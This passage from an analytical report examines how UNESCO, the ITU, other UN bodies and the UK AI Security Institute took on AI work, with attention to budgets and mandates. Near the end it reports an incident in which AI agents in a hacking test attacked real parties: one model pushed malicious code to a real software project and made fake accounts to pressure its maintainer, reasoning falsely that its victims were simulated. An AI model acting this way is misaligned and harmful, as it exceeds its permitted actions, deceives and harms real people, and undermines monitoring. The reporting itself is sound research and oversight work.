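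UNESCO also began helping countries set up their own bioethics committees, and had helped create 14 by the time of the study. These committees could put the declarations into practice, and they gave UNESCO a group in each country with a reason to support its work. Littoz-Monnet explains the programme using Downs's theory, which holds that new agencies need to find outside supporters quickly.

Littoz-Monnet identifies three tactics in this history. Officials behaved as if the new work followed from what UNESCO already did, and never announced that they were taking over a field (naturalisation). They presented moral disagreements as technical questions (technicalisation). They also recruited respected experts, whose authority made the work harder to challenge (expertisation). A former president of the committee said that giving the drafting to experts had produced an "independent, depoliticized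 reading of the issue".

Outside donors hardly feature in this account. It suggests that a secretariat can expand its work a long way through its leaders' interests and good use of experts. This fits Liu's picture of ambitious senior officials, but not the idea that such officials wait for their organisation's most powerful member state. The staff's influence also had limits. All three declarations were non-binding, and UNESCO dropped the idea of a convention against human reproductive cloning in 2011 because member states couldn't agree.

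The OECD's capability indicators have some of the same features. The OECD says it is "well positioned" to assess AI because it is independent and authoritative, and it recruited dozens of experts to do so. But an organisation with a real advantage would probably do the same. The OECD has long experience of comparing students' skills across countries, which is relevant to measuring AI, while UNESCO had to acquire its knowledge of bioethics from outside. The tactics Littoz-Monnet describes can explain how staff expanded their organisation's work, but their presence isn't enough to show that the expansion was unwarranted.

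### UNESCO's AI work and the American withdrawal

UNESCO's AI programme developed in a similar order to its work on bioethics. The 2021 Recommendation came first, and UNESCO then began helping governments apply it. Besides the readiness assessments, UNESCO runs an online observatory that offers research, examples of good practice and toolkits. K4DD notes that the observatory also covers neurotechnology (devices that read or influence the brain).

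A readiness assessment is well suited to earmarked funding because it covers a single country, which may be one the donor particularly wants to help, and ends with a report. The national officials who worked on it may also become supporters of UNESCO, as the bioethics committees did. But these features would make assessments attractive even if UNESCO paid for all of them from dues. To show that donors had steered the programme, we would need to know what each assessment cost, who paid for it and what the staff had wanted to do instead. Without that information, donor influence over UNESCO's AI work is a reasonable guess based on how earmarking works elsewhere.

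Member states also have a strong reply to the charge of mission creep. They adopted the Recommendation themselves, and countries with few AI specialists may find an assessment more useful than a technical paper on deceptive models. There is also little sign that this work displaces technical research. The Recommendation deals with human rights, inclusion and the environment, and the people who review a country's AI laws would not otherwise be doing alignment research. If their work displaces anything, it is more likely to be UNESCO's own older programmes, such as education, which Liu found had declined in UNESCO's job advertisements.

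Those programmes may soon have less money. *A blessing or a curse?* (2025), an article on international health organisations, lists UNESCO among major bodies with growing funding problems. In July 2025 the United States announced it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. A departing member stops paying dues, which are the money the secretariat can spend most freely.

This could increase the influence of other donors. A hypothetical organisation has €60 million in dues and €40 million in earmarked funds. If a member that pays a fifth of the dues leaves, dues fall to €48 million and the earmarked share of the budget rises from 40 to 45 per cent, even though other contributions stay the same. If the secretariat then tries to replace the lost €12 million, it will probably have to offer donors projects they like. Countries that want help with AI policy might find donors willing to pay for it,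 so UNESCO's AI work could grow while UNESCO as a whole shrinks.

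## How the ITU and other UN bodies compete to own the AI issue

An agency that governments already associate with AI will find it easier to raise money for AI work. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has been building that association since 2017, when it held its first AI for Good summit. It now writes AI standards and helps run most of the UN's newer AI bodies. But it has few people who could study whether an AI system is deceiving its users, and so do the UN bodies around it, judging by their published work.

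### Issue ownership in parties and agencies

The idea of issue ownership comes from research on elections. In 1996 the political scientist John Petrocik argued that voters trust each party more on certain problems. In the United States, Democrats had the advantage on social welfare and Republicans on crime and defence. A party earns this trust by paying attention to a problem for years, usually because its core supporters care about it. Its candidates then try to make the campaign about that problem. Trust can also shift temporarily if the party in office handles a problem badly.

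Agencies have no voters, but governments, donors, companies and other agencies all decide where to send their requests and money. An agency can win them over by holding events that ministers attend, recruiting experts or writing standards that companies adopt. It can also persuade governments to name it in a resolution. Elections have no equivalent, since no law makes crime a Republican issue. Unlike candidates competing for a single seat, agencies can also share an issue by running joint activities.

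Ownership in both cases depends on what people believe about a body's ability. Voters have some chance to check those beliefs, because they notice when prices or crime go up. A government can hardly tell whether an agency has made AI systems safer, so it may judge the agency by how often it hears the agency's name.

### Niches and forum shopping

In 2016 Kenneth Abbott, Jessica Green and Robert Keohane used ideas from ecology to explain why formal intergovernmental organisations had almost stopped multiplying while private bodies that set international rules were spreading quickly. Organisations compete for money and members much as species compete for food. Formal intergovernmental organisations already crowd their environment, so new ones struggle. Private bodies are cheap to set up and can change direction easily, so they can settle in niches where few others want the same resources. Their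 main example was climate policy.

If the same forces apply to AI, UN agencies should do best by specialising, with the ITU working on networks and UNESCO on ethics. Under this theory, some work may also never get done, either because nobody has noticed the niche or because no organisation could find enough money and staff to survive in it.

Governments can benefit from having several agencies work on AI, because they can take a question to whichever one is most likely to give the answer they want. This is called forum shopping. A rich democracy that wants flexible principles can go to the OECD. A poorer country may prefer the UN, where it has a vote, and a country with many engineers on standards committees may prefer the ITU. To attract these governments, an agency has to offer something they can't get elsewhere.

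### How the ITU built its claim

The ITU's Constitution made international telecommunications its subject. Since its 1998 Plenipotentiary Conference (the meeting held every four years to set its direction), the ITU has also taken on information technology and more studies of the internet, according to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). Member states still disagree about how far this expansion should go. The Internet Society has a stake in the dispute because it supports the open standards bodies whose work the ITU might take over. It accepts ITU studies of AI as long as they stay within the agency's technical remit and don't duplicate other organizations' work.

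The ITU's members added AI to its mandate through resolutions, without changing the treaty. The 2022 Plenipotentiary in Bucharest adopted Resolution 214, on AI and telecommunications, and the ITU's standards and development conferences followed with AI resolutions in 2024 and 2025. The AI for Good summits had been running for years by then, so staff seem to have moved first and members to have approved later, much as happened with bioethics at UNESCO. Member states have now asked for a good deal of this work, which makes it harder to accuse the ITU of mission creep.

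The secretariat had counted more than 100 AI activities by March 2026, according to the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). The 2025 summit, combined with another UN meeting, drew over 11,000 people from 169 countries. The ITU also runs start-up contests, a robotics challenge for young people and almost daily webinars. It is working with the UN's food agency on an AI service that advises small farmers in Lesotho. In November 2026 it launched a pledge on AI and climate with the presidency of the COP31 climate summit, according to O'Grady's *ITU and COP31 launch effort to advance climate-conscious AI*.

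The standards work is closer to the ITU's original mandate. The ITU has published or is developing more than 470 AI standards and related documents. Many of the examples the secretariat gives are telecommunications engineering, such as using machine learning to predict call quality, balance network load or monitor the radio spectrum. This engineering work can't reasonably be called mandate creep, and few other organisations are as well placed to do it.

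There is some direct evidence that the ITU secretariat values visibility. It told its governing Council that AI for Good creates "viral moments that significantly elevate ITU's visibility and credibility". A secretariat that wants money will describe its successes, but this one chose to count press coverage among them. In 2025 it also reviewed all its AI activities to decide which to expand, keep or close. Its stated criteria were strategic priority, potential to grow, risk, funding and the resources required, so an activity could do well on all of them without having changed anything outside the ITU.

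### Who does the work

The 2025 review found just over 40 staff acting as "AI curators". The title and description suggest that they mostly organise programmes and contributors. In March 2026 the secretariat asked the Council for 1 million Swiss francs from the previous year's savings to "reinforce ITU's leadership in AI and innovation", according to the ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026).

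The same request included money to process satellite filings faster. A government has to file a satellite operator's plans with the ITU before the operator can rely on international protection for its radio frequencies. These filings were taking about 14 months to process, and the secretariat wanted to cut this to about four. This core duty, which no other organisation can perform, had fallen behind while AI for Good was growing.

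The budget doesn't support the charge of displacement very well, despite appearances. The Council's final resolution, which has the same title, *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026), doubled the proposed sum for the backlog to 1 million francs and kept another 1.3 million for the software behind it. Satellite filings got 2.3 million francs from the savings in total, and AI got 1 million. The secretariat also blamed the delays on old software and dependence on a few experts, neither of which began with AI.

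The Council specified that the AI money would pay for 18 consultants and short-term project staff for AI for Good in 2026 and 2027, or about 56,000 francs each. At that price the ITU can hire people to run competitions and webinars, but it could hardly compete for researchers who test advanced models. The Council also told the Secretary-General to report on how the platform could be sustained, counting all the voluntary money and help in kind it receives. At the same session, some members had asked the ITU to rely less on outside consultants, according to the ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026).

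### What governments wanted from the ITU in 2026

The United States and Canada helped to write Resolution 214 in 2022, but four years later the United States wanted to restrict it. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, describes an American proposal that would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and barred the ITU from supporting AI governance, regulation or ethics. Rutkowski calls the five other proposals modest. They came from African, European and Arab states, from Australia, and from China, India and Vietnam jointly.

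The US government objected more to international control of AI in general than to the ITU. White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and that the technology couldn't bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control" (Daily Tribune, *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September President Trump called such control a "globalist scheme" (CNA, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026).

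Other members worried that the ITU was spreading its resources too thinly. In January a group drafting the agency's next strategic plan failed to agree on a text, partly because members were divided over whether to limit the strategy to its technical mandate. The RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, reported the deadlock. By May the Council had a revised draft that it could endorse.

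Governments that wanted the ITU to do more had different reasons. Egypt led a resolution directing the ITU's development arm to provide technical help and training, especially for poorer countries. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that Egypt first had to answer concerns from other states and regional groups. A country with few AI specialists clearly benefits from free training by a body in which it has a vote.

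China's interest is in standards, and its steady attendance at the ITU is a form of forum shopping. A Chinese delegate led an Asia-Pacific proposal for an ITU resolution on AI safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran, according to APT's *New Res (AI)*. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) argues that China has understood, as other countries have not, that standards bodies make the rules when governments can't agree on treaties. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's study group on security, complained at the July summit that Western executives no longer knew what the ITU was, while the Chinese had "organized themselves".

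At the Plenipotentiary in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, governments agreed to promote "secure and interoperable" uses of AI, support international AI standards that make communications more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes this as an expansion of the ITU's AI work.

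Those published priorities don't mention AI governance, regulation or ethics. Perhaps the Americans got part of what they wanted, or perhaps a short press summary left the contentious parts out. The ITU has restricted access to the Final Acts, which contain the decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Of the 179 attending states, 158 signed the Final Acts.

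Liu's theory that secretariats follow their most powerful member predicts that the ITU will retreat from AI now that the United States has turned against this kind of work. The ITU hadn't done so by the end of 2026, but it still could, because the resolutions are recent and most of the AI for Good money just described runs out in 2027.

### A crowded field

Before governments created any new UN body for AI, the UN agencies had formed their own, the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, led by the ITU and UNESCO. In May 2024 the group produced the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), recommending a "networked approach" in which the existing agencies keep their roles and cooperate more. Many independent scholars share this position. It is also what one would expect from a group of existing agencies, because a new organisation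 would have threatened their territory (in Downs's sense).

The threat came from UN headquarters in New York, where Secretary-General António Guterres had set up an advisory board that was drafting plans for a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund and an AI office. In mid-2024 Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official writing for the think tank CEPA, accused headquarters of "bureaucratic empire building" and of ignoring AI work that the specialised agencies already did more openly. She sided with agencies such as the ITU on which part of the UN should own AI.

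Governments created the panel and the dialogue, and three rival bodies, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office, run the joint secretariat for both. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, back to back with the ITU's summit. The timing saved delegates a journey and brought people interested in the dialogue to the ITU's event.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members serving three-year terms. Most are AI experts, but one is the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, The Republic reports. In the General Assembly vote on the panel, the United States voted no and Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. Days before the Geneva meetings, the panel published a preliminary report. In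 it, the panel warned that governments may get the facts they need for AI policy too late to use them, according to Stokel-Walker.

At the summit that followed, the ITU launched another body, the AI for Good Global Commission. It has more than 40 members, including heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but neither the American nor the Chinese government is a member. The commission is meant to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides, but it has no power to make rules. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), civil society groups welcomed the ITU's leadership but asked for a meaningful role in the commission, which had no members from such groups or from universities.

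The ITU modelled the commission on the Broadband Commission, which it founded with UNESCO in 2010 to promote internet access. Stokel-Walker points out that a quarter of the world's people are still offline 15 years later. That is a harsh test, because nobody knows how many would be offline without the Broadband Commission. The model still suits an agency that wants to own an issue, because famous members bring attention and cost much less than a research programme.

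### Duplication and useful redundancy

The ITU's annual list of AI projects across the UN grew from 406 projects in 2024 to 729 in 2025. Some of the growth may come from better reporting, and projects on the same subject don't necessarily repeat each other. But there is some overlap. For example, the ITU has a framework for assessing how ready a country or sector is for AI, and UNESCO has its own readiness assessments. A ministry with three digital policy officials may have to answer similar questions twice and attend twice as many meetings.

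The main scholarly discussion of this problem is by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, who asked in 2020 whether the world should have one central organisation for AI. They argued that a single body would have more political weight and would spare small countries the cost of following many forums. But it might also be slow and hard to reform, and it would have to choose between strict rules that deter states from joining and lax rules that achieve little. They saw some merit in forum shopping, since a government stuck in one organisation can make progress in another. They concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, which they expected to continue for now.

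There is also an older argument that overlap can make government more reliable. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau compared agencies to the parts of an aircraft, where engineers install a second system in case the first one fails. Suppose that an assessment of a new AI system has a probability p of missing a serious danger. If two bodies each make an assessment, the probability that both miss it is

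p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their mistakes. With p at 20 per cent and fully independent mistakes, the danger slips past both bodies only 4 per cent of the time. If ρ is 0.5, this rises to 12 per cent. If they always make the same mistakes, it is 20 per cent, and the second assessment was a waste of money.

The UN's various AI bodies do not look fully independent of one another, because the ITU and UNESCO lead the working group and help to run both the panel and the dialogue. If all these bodies rely on the test results that AI companies choose to publish, they will tend to miss the same things. The panel's members are outside experts, though, so its scientific judgement should be more independent than its administration.

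Duplication is also more useful for some tasks than for others. A second toolkit for national AI strategies adds little if the first is good. But two teams that independently test whether a model hides its abilities could catch each other's errors, especially if they use different methods, since specialists disagree about how to run such tests. UN bodies overlap a lot in training, events and advice, but hardly at all in this kind of testing.

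### Who claims the hardest problems

The closest the ITU has come to hard evaluation is a standard called F.748.44, adopted in March 2025. Its backers describe it as the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most chatbots. At the July 2026 summit they launched an initiative, led by a Chinese state-backed research academy, to build a shared testing system around it. A common method would help governments compare results from different laboratories, but it can't include a test for deception until researchers design one. Standardising a weak test might even do harm, because companies could pass it and ministers would take the result as proof of safety.

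One ITU study group is writing security standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and a new group will study how to verify an agent's identity. This work is useful and fairly difficult. It would help a bank establish whose agent is trying to move money, but not whether the agent is doing what its owner intended, which is the alignment problem.

Elsewhere the subject comes up mainly in documents. An academic advisory body at the ITU is preparing a report that covers artificial general intelligence, among other topics. Hill's *Call for AI red lines* (October 2025) urged an ITU expert group to support binding treaty provisions on AI in international telecommunications. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said at the July summit that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Red lines would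 also depend on reliable tests, as the OECD's risk thresholds do.

The scientific panel has the strongest claim to understand these problems, but governments created it to assess existing research, and it has no laboratory. It could still help by telling governments plainly which tests don't work. A minister who won't fund alignment research on one institute's advice might fund it if 40 experts chosen by the UN gave the same advice.

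Like the OECD, the ITU had no alignment team to shrink, so AI for Good has probably taken nothing from hard research there. But the ITU and other UN bodies could draw government attention away from that research. A government that sees a standard and a commission with famous members may believe the UN is already handling AI testing, and so have less reason to pay for research itself. This risk is plausible, but there is no evidence yet of a government reasoning this way.

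An agency can own some issues without employing many specialists. Companies and governments lend the ITU engineers, who do most of the drafting in its study groups. This system works for network standards because firms want their equipment to connect with everyone else's. It also rewards countries that send many people, as China does. The system would work less well for tests of dangerous abilities, because few organisations have the right researchers to lend, and those that do include the companies whose models would be tested.

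In its 2024 white paper, the working group of UN staff advised the UN to develop "in-house granular and comprehensive AI expertise". The ITU's 2026 account of its AI work mentions neither access to unreleased models nor a team to test them. When companies show a new model to a public body before release, they show it to a national institute. In the autumn of 2026 UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, called for compulsory reporting of AI incidents. According to Arete News, it did so after OpenAI had notified it of activity that targeted its system more than 16,000 times.

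## What the UK institute has done with more money and a changing mandate

Unlike the OECD, UNESCO and the ITU, the UK AI Security Institute employs alignment researchers. It also has far more money than its American counterpart and has taken on new tasks under three prime ministers. If extra work displaces hard research anywhere, it ought to do so here. The institute has published a good deal of difficult alignment work, some of it prompted by its own mistakes. But it hasn't published what share of its budget goes to this work, so outsiders can't rule out displacement.

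### How ministers changed the mandate

| Date | Change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | The Foundation Model Taskforce starts work | Rishi Sunak's government |
| November 2023 | The taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | Rishi Sunak's government |
| February 2025 | A new name, a criminal misuse team and an instruction to test models from any country | Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary under Keir Starmer |
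| July 2026 | A move to the Cabinet Office | Andy Burnham |
| November 2026 | Work on international standards and help for other countries | Andy Burnham |

Staff may have suggested some of these changes, as UNESCO's officials did with bioethics, but the government announced the recent ones as ministers' decisions.

The most disputed change came in February 2025, when Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he told MPs that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on", according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department were handling. In a letter to the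 chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing all models, "open or closed", and had set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

Kyle therefore presented the institute's remit as unchanged. It is arguably narrower in its attention to biased algorithms, but broader in the number of teams. The journalist Tom Quinn saw the renaming as part of a wider political shift, similar to Donald Trump's retreat from the Biden administration's more cautious approach to AI.

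Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate the institute's mandate from its operational scope. The mandate in the founding paper was to study the risks of advanced AI, without limiting these to security, so Kyle narrowed its range of subjects. He also gave the institute more to do within that range. The staff's work seems to have changed less than either reading suggests. The renamed institute still lists human influence and societal resilience among its research areas, and neither was among Kyle's examples.

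Kyle's examples of priorities all involved people misusing AI. He mentioned alignment only near the end of both documents, where he cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might also come "from the models themselves". In October 2025 the government minister Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, listed autonomous systems alongside cyber-attacks, weapons and crime. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that one of the institute's founding purposes had been "to work with developers to strengthen security and alignment before models are released" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*).

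Ministers had changed how they described the institute's original purpose. An alignment researcher who needed to justify a project could cite a closing paragraph in early 2025, and a stated founding purpose a year and a half later. That should make hard research more secure for now, but a future minister could describe the institute's purpose differently again.

### Closer to the Prime Minister

In July 2026 Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026). More precisely, Computer Weekly reports that ministers said it would join the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This office also contains 10 Downing Street and a taskforce on AI strategy.

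The reorganisation also moved responsibility for AI adoption in the wider economy to the business department and the government's AI incubator to the culture department. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, warns that Burnham may have divided AI policy among too many departments for anyone to oversee it properly. One consultant who works closely with the government told Ball in July that he expected to get nothing done until September or October.

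The institute's leadership changed at about the same time. By September Henry de Zoete was its director. Jade Leung, who had been its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, left those full-time jobs at the end of that month for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

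Reorganisations can slow research even when its budget isn't cut, and this one may have. But the institute published a report on a serious security incident two weeks after the move, and a detailed alignment study in October, so at least some of its researchers kept working.

Being close to the Prime Minister gives the institute's leaders influence and interesting policy work, which Dunleavy's theory would predict they enjoy. It also brings requests that are hard to refuse, such as Burnham's call in November for work on international standards.

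MPs had less success getting the institute's attention. In July the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute's staff for an inquiry into AI and work. In early September the committee's chair complained to de Zoete that the institute had only just replied, and had offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The delay fits Carpenter's point that an agency with several audiences has to decide which to satisfy first, but it may mean little, because the staff had spent those weeks changing departments and investigating the security incident.

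### The budget behind the announcements

The June 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reports that the money was part of a £2 billion allocation for AI from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If the institute's share is spread evenly over those four years, it comes to £60 million a year.

The website of the institute (AISI) gives a similar figure, £66 million a year, but the page is out of date. It still lists an interim director who has left that post and places the institute in the department that Burnham abolished. Its figure of more than 100 technical staff may be equally old.

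These figures suggest that before October 2026 ministers were giving the institute more tasks while its planned budget stayed roughly flat. New tasks are more likely to displace existing work under those conditions than when the budget grows with them, because the institute has to staff each one by moving people from existing work or waiting for someone to leave.

On 24 October the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not say how many years the money covers. If the institute spent it all in one year, its budget would triple from £60 million to £180 million. Spread over three years, the money would raise the budget by two-thirds, to £100 million a year, and over four years by half, to £90 million a year.

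The Treasury said the money would support "testing and research", including testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. It didn't mention alignment. The research could include alignment, and a press release doesn't settle how money will be spent. But if ministers have reserved most of the £120 million for tests and standards, a small share for alignment would reflect their preferences, and we could learn little from it about the staff's. A director free to divide the money would face the multitask problem, because tests and standards are easier to show to a minister than alignment research is.

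Some of the larger sums associated with the institute are not its own money. Its website advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing resources, but those belong to national programmes that many researchers use. The Treasury's October announcement included four main items under AI security, worth £415 million in total, of which the institute received £120 million, or 29 per cent. The rest went to a biosecurity initiative (£165 million), a new centre to find weaknesses in computer systems (£70 million) and a "cyber shield" (£60 million).

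Ministers could have given all of this to the institute. Instead, they created other bodies to do some of the large, practical jobs, which should relieve the pressure on the institute's researchers. It also means that AI security as a whole can grow quickly without any of the money going to alignment research.

### What the staff work on

The institute's public list of research areas covers cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. "Control" means limiting what an AI system can do even if it is somewhat misaligned, and "autonomy" covers abilities that could help a system escape oversight. The list gives only examples and omits biological and chemical risks, which ministers regularly mention as part of the institute's work.

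Cyber testing has produced some of the institute's clearest results. According to Narayan's September statement, the institute found that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or more than fivefold a year, and the newest models were ahead of that trend. In another study, the institute reports that two recent Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two were GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

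A minister can use that second result directly. If a closed model becomes dangerously good at hacking, the government has perhaps half a year before criminals can download a similar model. Visible, measurable work like this can be very useful, so a large cyber team wouldn't by itself show that the institute had its priorities wrong.

In biology, the institute works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess what models can do in areas of science with both peaceful and military uses. Publishing detailed results might help someone build a weapon, so a short public record in this area is poor evidence of how much work the staff do.

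The work on safeguards is also partly hidden. In March 2026 the government said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed many weaknesses the institute found in their models before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government did not say how many weaknesses there were or describe them. Persuasion research is far more public, as the institute ran large experiments on how conversational AI changes people's views and published them in *Science*.

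Alignment work takes place both inside and outside the institute. Its staff tested two of Anthropic's released models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and an unreleased version of Opus 4.5. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that methods for testing alignment are still at an early stage, because testers have to find out whether a model will misbehave as well as whether it could. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) described the institute's methods in a technical report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which other researchers can criticise or reuse.

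Outside researchers receive grants through the Alignment Project. Narayan's written answer from March, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes it as a group of funders that will distribute up to £27 million for basic research on making AI systems follow human goals. He was replying to a question about losing control of AI, and he also mentioned the institute's own research on whether models could evade oversight or would choose to misbehave.

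That £27 million is the most concrete figure for alignment, but it is hard to compare with the institute's budget. If the funders spent all of it over three years, that would be £9 million a year, or about 14 per cent of the £66 million budget listed on the institute's website. The institute presumably pays only part of this, because the project has several funders. If it contributed £15 million, it would spend £5 million a year, or less than 8 per cent of its budget. Neither estimate includes the salaries and computing costs of the institute's own alignment researchers, which could easily be larger than the grants.

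The institute's publicity doesn't show what share of its money goes to alignment either. The three items featured on its homepage were the comparison of open and closed models, the persuasion experiments and a research agreement with Google DeepMind. A press officer might pick the same three to interest visitors whether alignment received 5 per cent of the money or 40.

These figures support only the conclusion that alignment work has continued under the institute's new name, with its own staff, methods and grants. It is unknown whether that work has grown as fast as the rest of the institute, or how much it would have received if staff had taken on fewer other tasks.

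### Access that others can withdraw

Much of the institute's most valuable work depends on seeing models before the public does, and that access depends on the American government as well as the companies. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Another peer said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make those models unavailable to anyone who wasn't an American citizen. Three months later the White House had companies withhold new models from the British testers for 17 days.

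British ministers have known about the weakness for years. Soon after the institute opened, a critic quoted by PoliticsHome described the government's approach as "reliant on the goodwill" of AI companies. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get legal powers, Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In August 2026 Narayan went a little further and said the government would consider compulsory testing if it proved necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He also called Britain's early access "really, really unique" and said only the United States shared it.

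That access gives the institute a reason to be careful. A company that lends a model can decide which version to lend, for how long and with how much information about its training. A routine hacking test may need only a few days with the model. To find out whether a model hides its intentions, researchers may want earlier versions, records of its reasoning and help from the people who trained it. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill may end up choosing tests that suit them. Open-weight models are an exception because staff can download them without asking.

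It is less obvious that this dependence would hurt alignment research. Companies want their products to follow instructions, so they may welcome free help with that problem from government scientists. They may be less happy about a finding that their model helps people build weapons. Voluntary access could even lead an institute to do more alignment research, if its researchers look for solutions more often than they report embarrassing failures.

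Publication is a bigger concern. If the institute finds a weakness and the company quietly fixes it, the public is safer, but outsiders cannot judge how serious the weakness was or whether the fix worked. Companies may also want to remove details from a finished report. In November the MP Liam Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Byrne did not name the evaluator, so his example is weak evidence about the UK institute, but the institute's staff also depend on Anthropic.

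The government has other reasons to stay on good terms with these firms, and the institute's staff can see them without anyone making a threat. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in free use of their models, twice what the government is spending on the lab.

To measure the effect of this, researchers would need to know which tests companies refused, which findings companies asked the institute to leave out, and how long each result took to appear. The best available case is the incident of July 2026, when the institute had to report very bad behaviour by a model from one of its most important partners.

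### The incident of July 2026

The incident began with a single hacking exercise, which the institute gave to AI agents 122 times, using several models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off some safety filters to find out what the models could do without them.

On 28 July the security team noticed unusual amounts of data leaving the institute's systems. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The staff contained the incident within about an hour and published a report a week later.

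In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other programs rely on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. No harm resulted, according to AISI (2026).

The institute shared the blame. Several AI companies had similar incidents that summer, and Narayan told Parliament that established security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented all of them. The institute stopped the relevant testing, restricted internet access and began monitoring its tests in real time.

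It also investigated why the model had behaved as it did, which was a much harder problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and reran it. They studied what the model did and the reasoning it produced, and questioned it about what the task allowed.

Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, as it had in the original incident, but its grounds were unsound. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

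These findings matter for alignment testing in general, because a company whose model misbehaves in a test can argue that the model knew nobody would get hurt. That defence is much weaker if the model will attack after making a poor argument that its victims are imaginary. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They also warn that such false justifications could make AI systems harder to monitor.

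The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but mentioned being in a test more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of testing. A routine test had led the institute's researchers to this question, which is one of the hardest in evaluation.

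Four of the five researchers who wrote the April report on alignment methods also worked on this investigation. The emergency in the cyber programme took months of a small alignment team's time away from other work, but it also gave them a real example of misaligned behaviour, which is rare and valuable, and they produced alignment research from it. In terms of the earlier model, testing helped hard research, at least in this case. A team that spent the same months helping with standard tests or drafting G20 papers would have produced much less alignment research.

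The case is also mildly reassuring about companies' influence. The institute published a damaging account of an Anthropic model and then disagreed with the company in public. Anthropic did its own investigation and also judged the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). We still don't know what the institute would do if a company rejected its findings and asked it not to publish them.

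### The letter of 29 November

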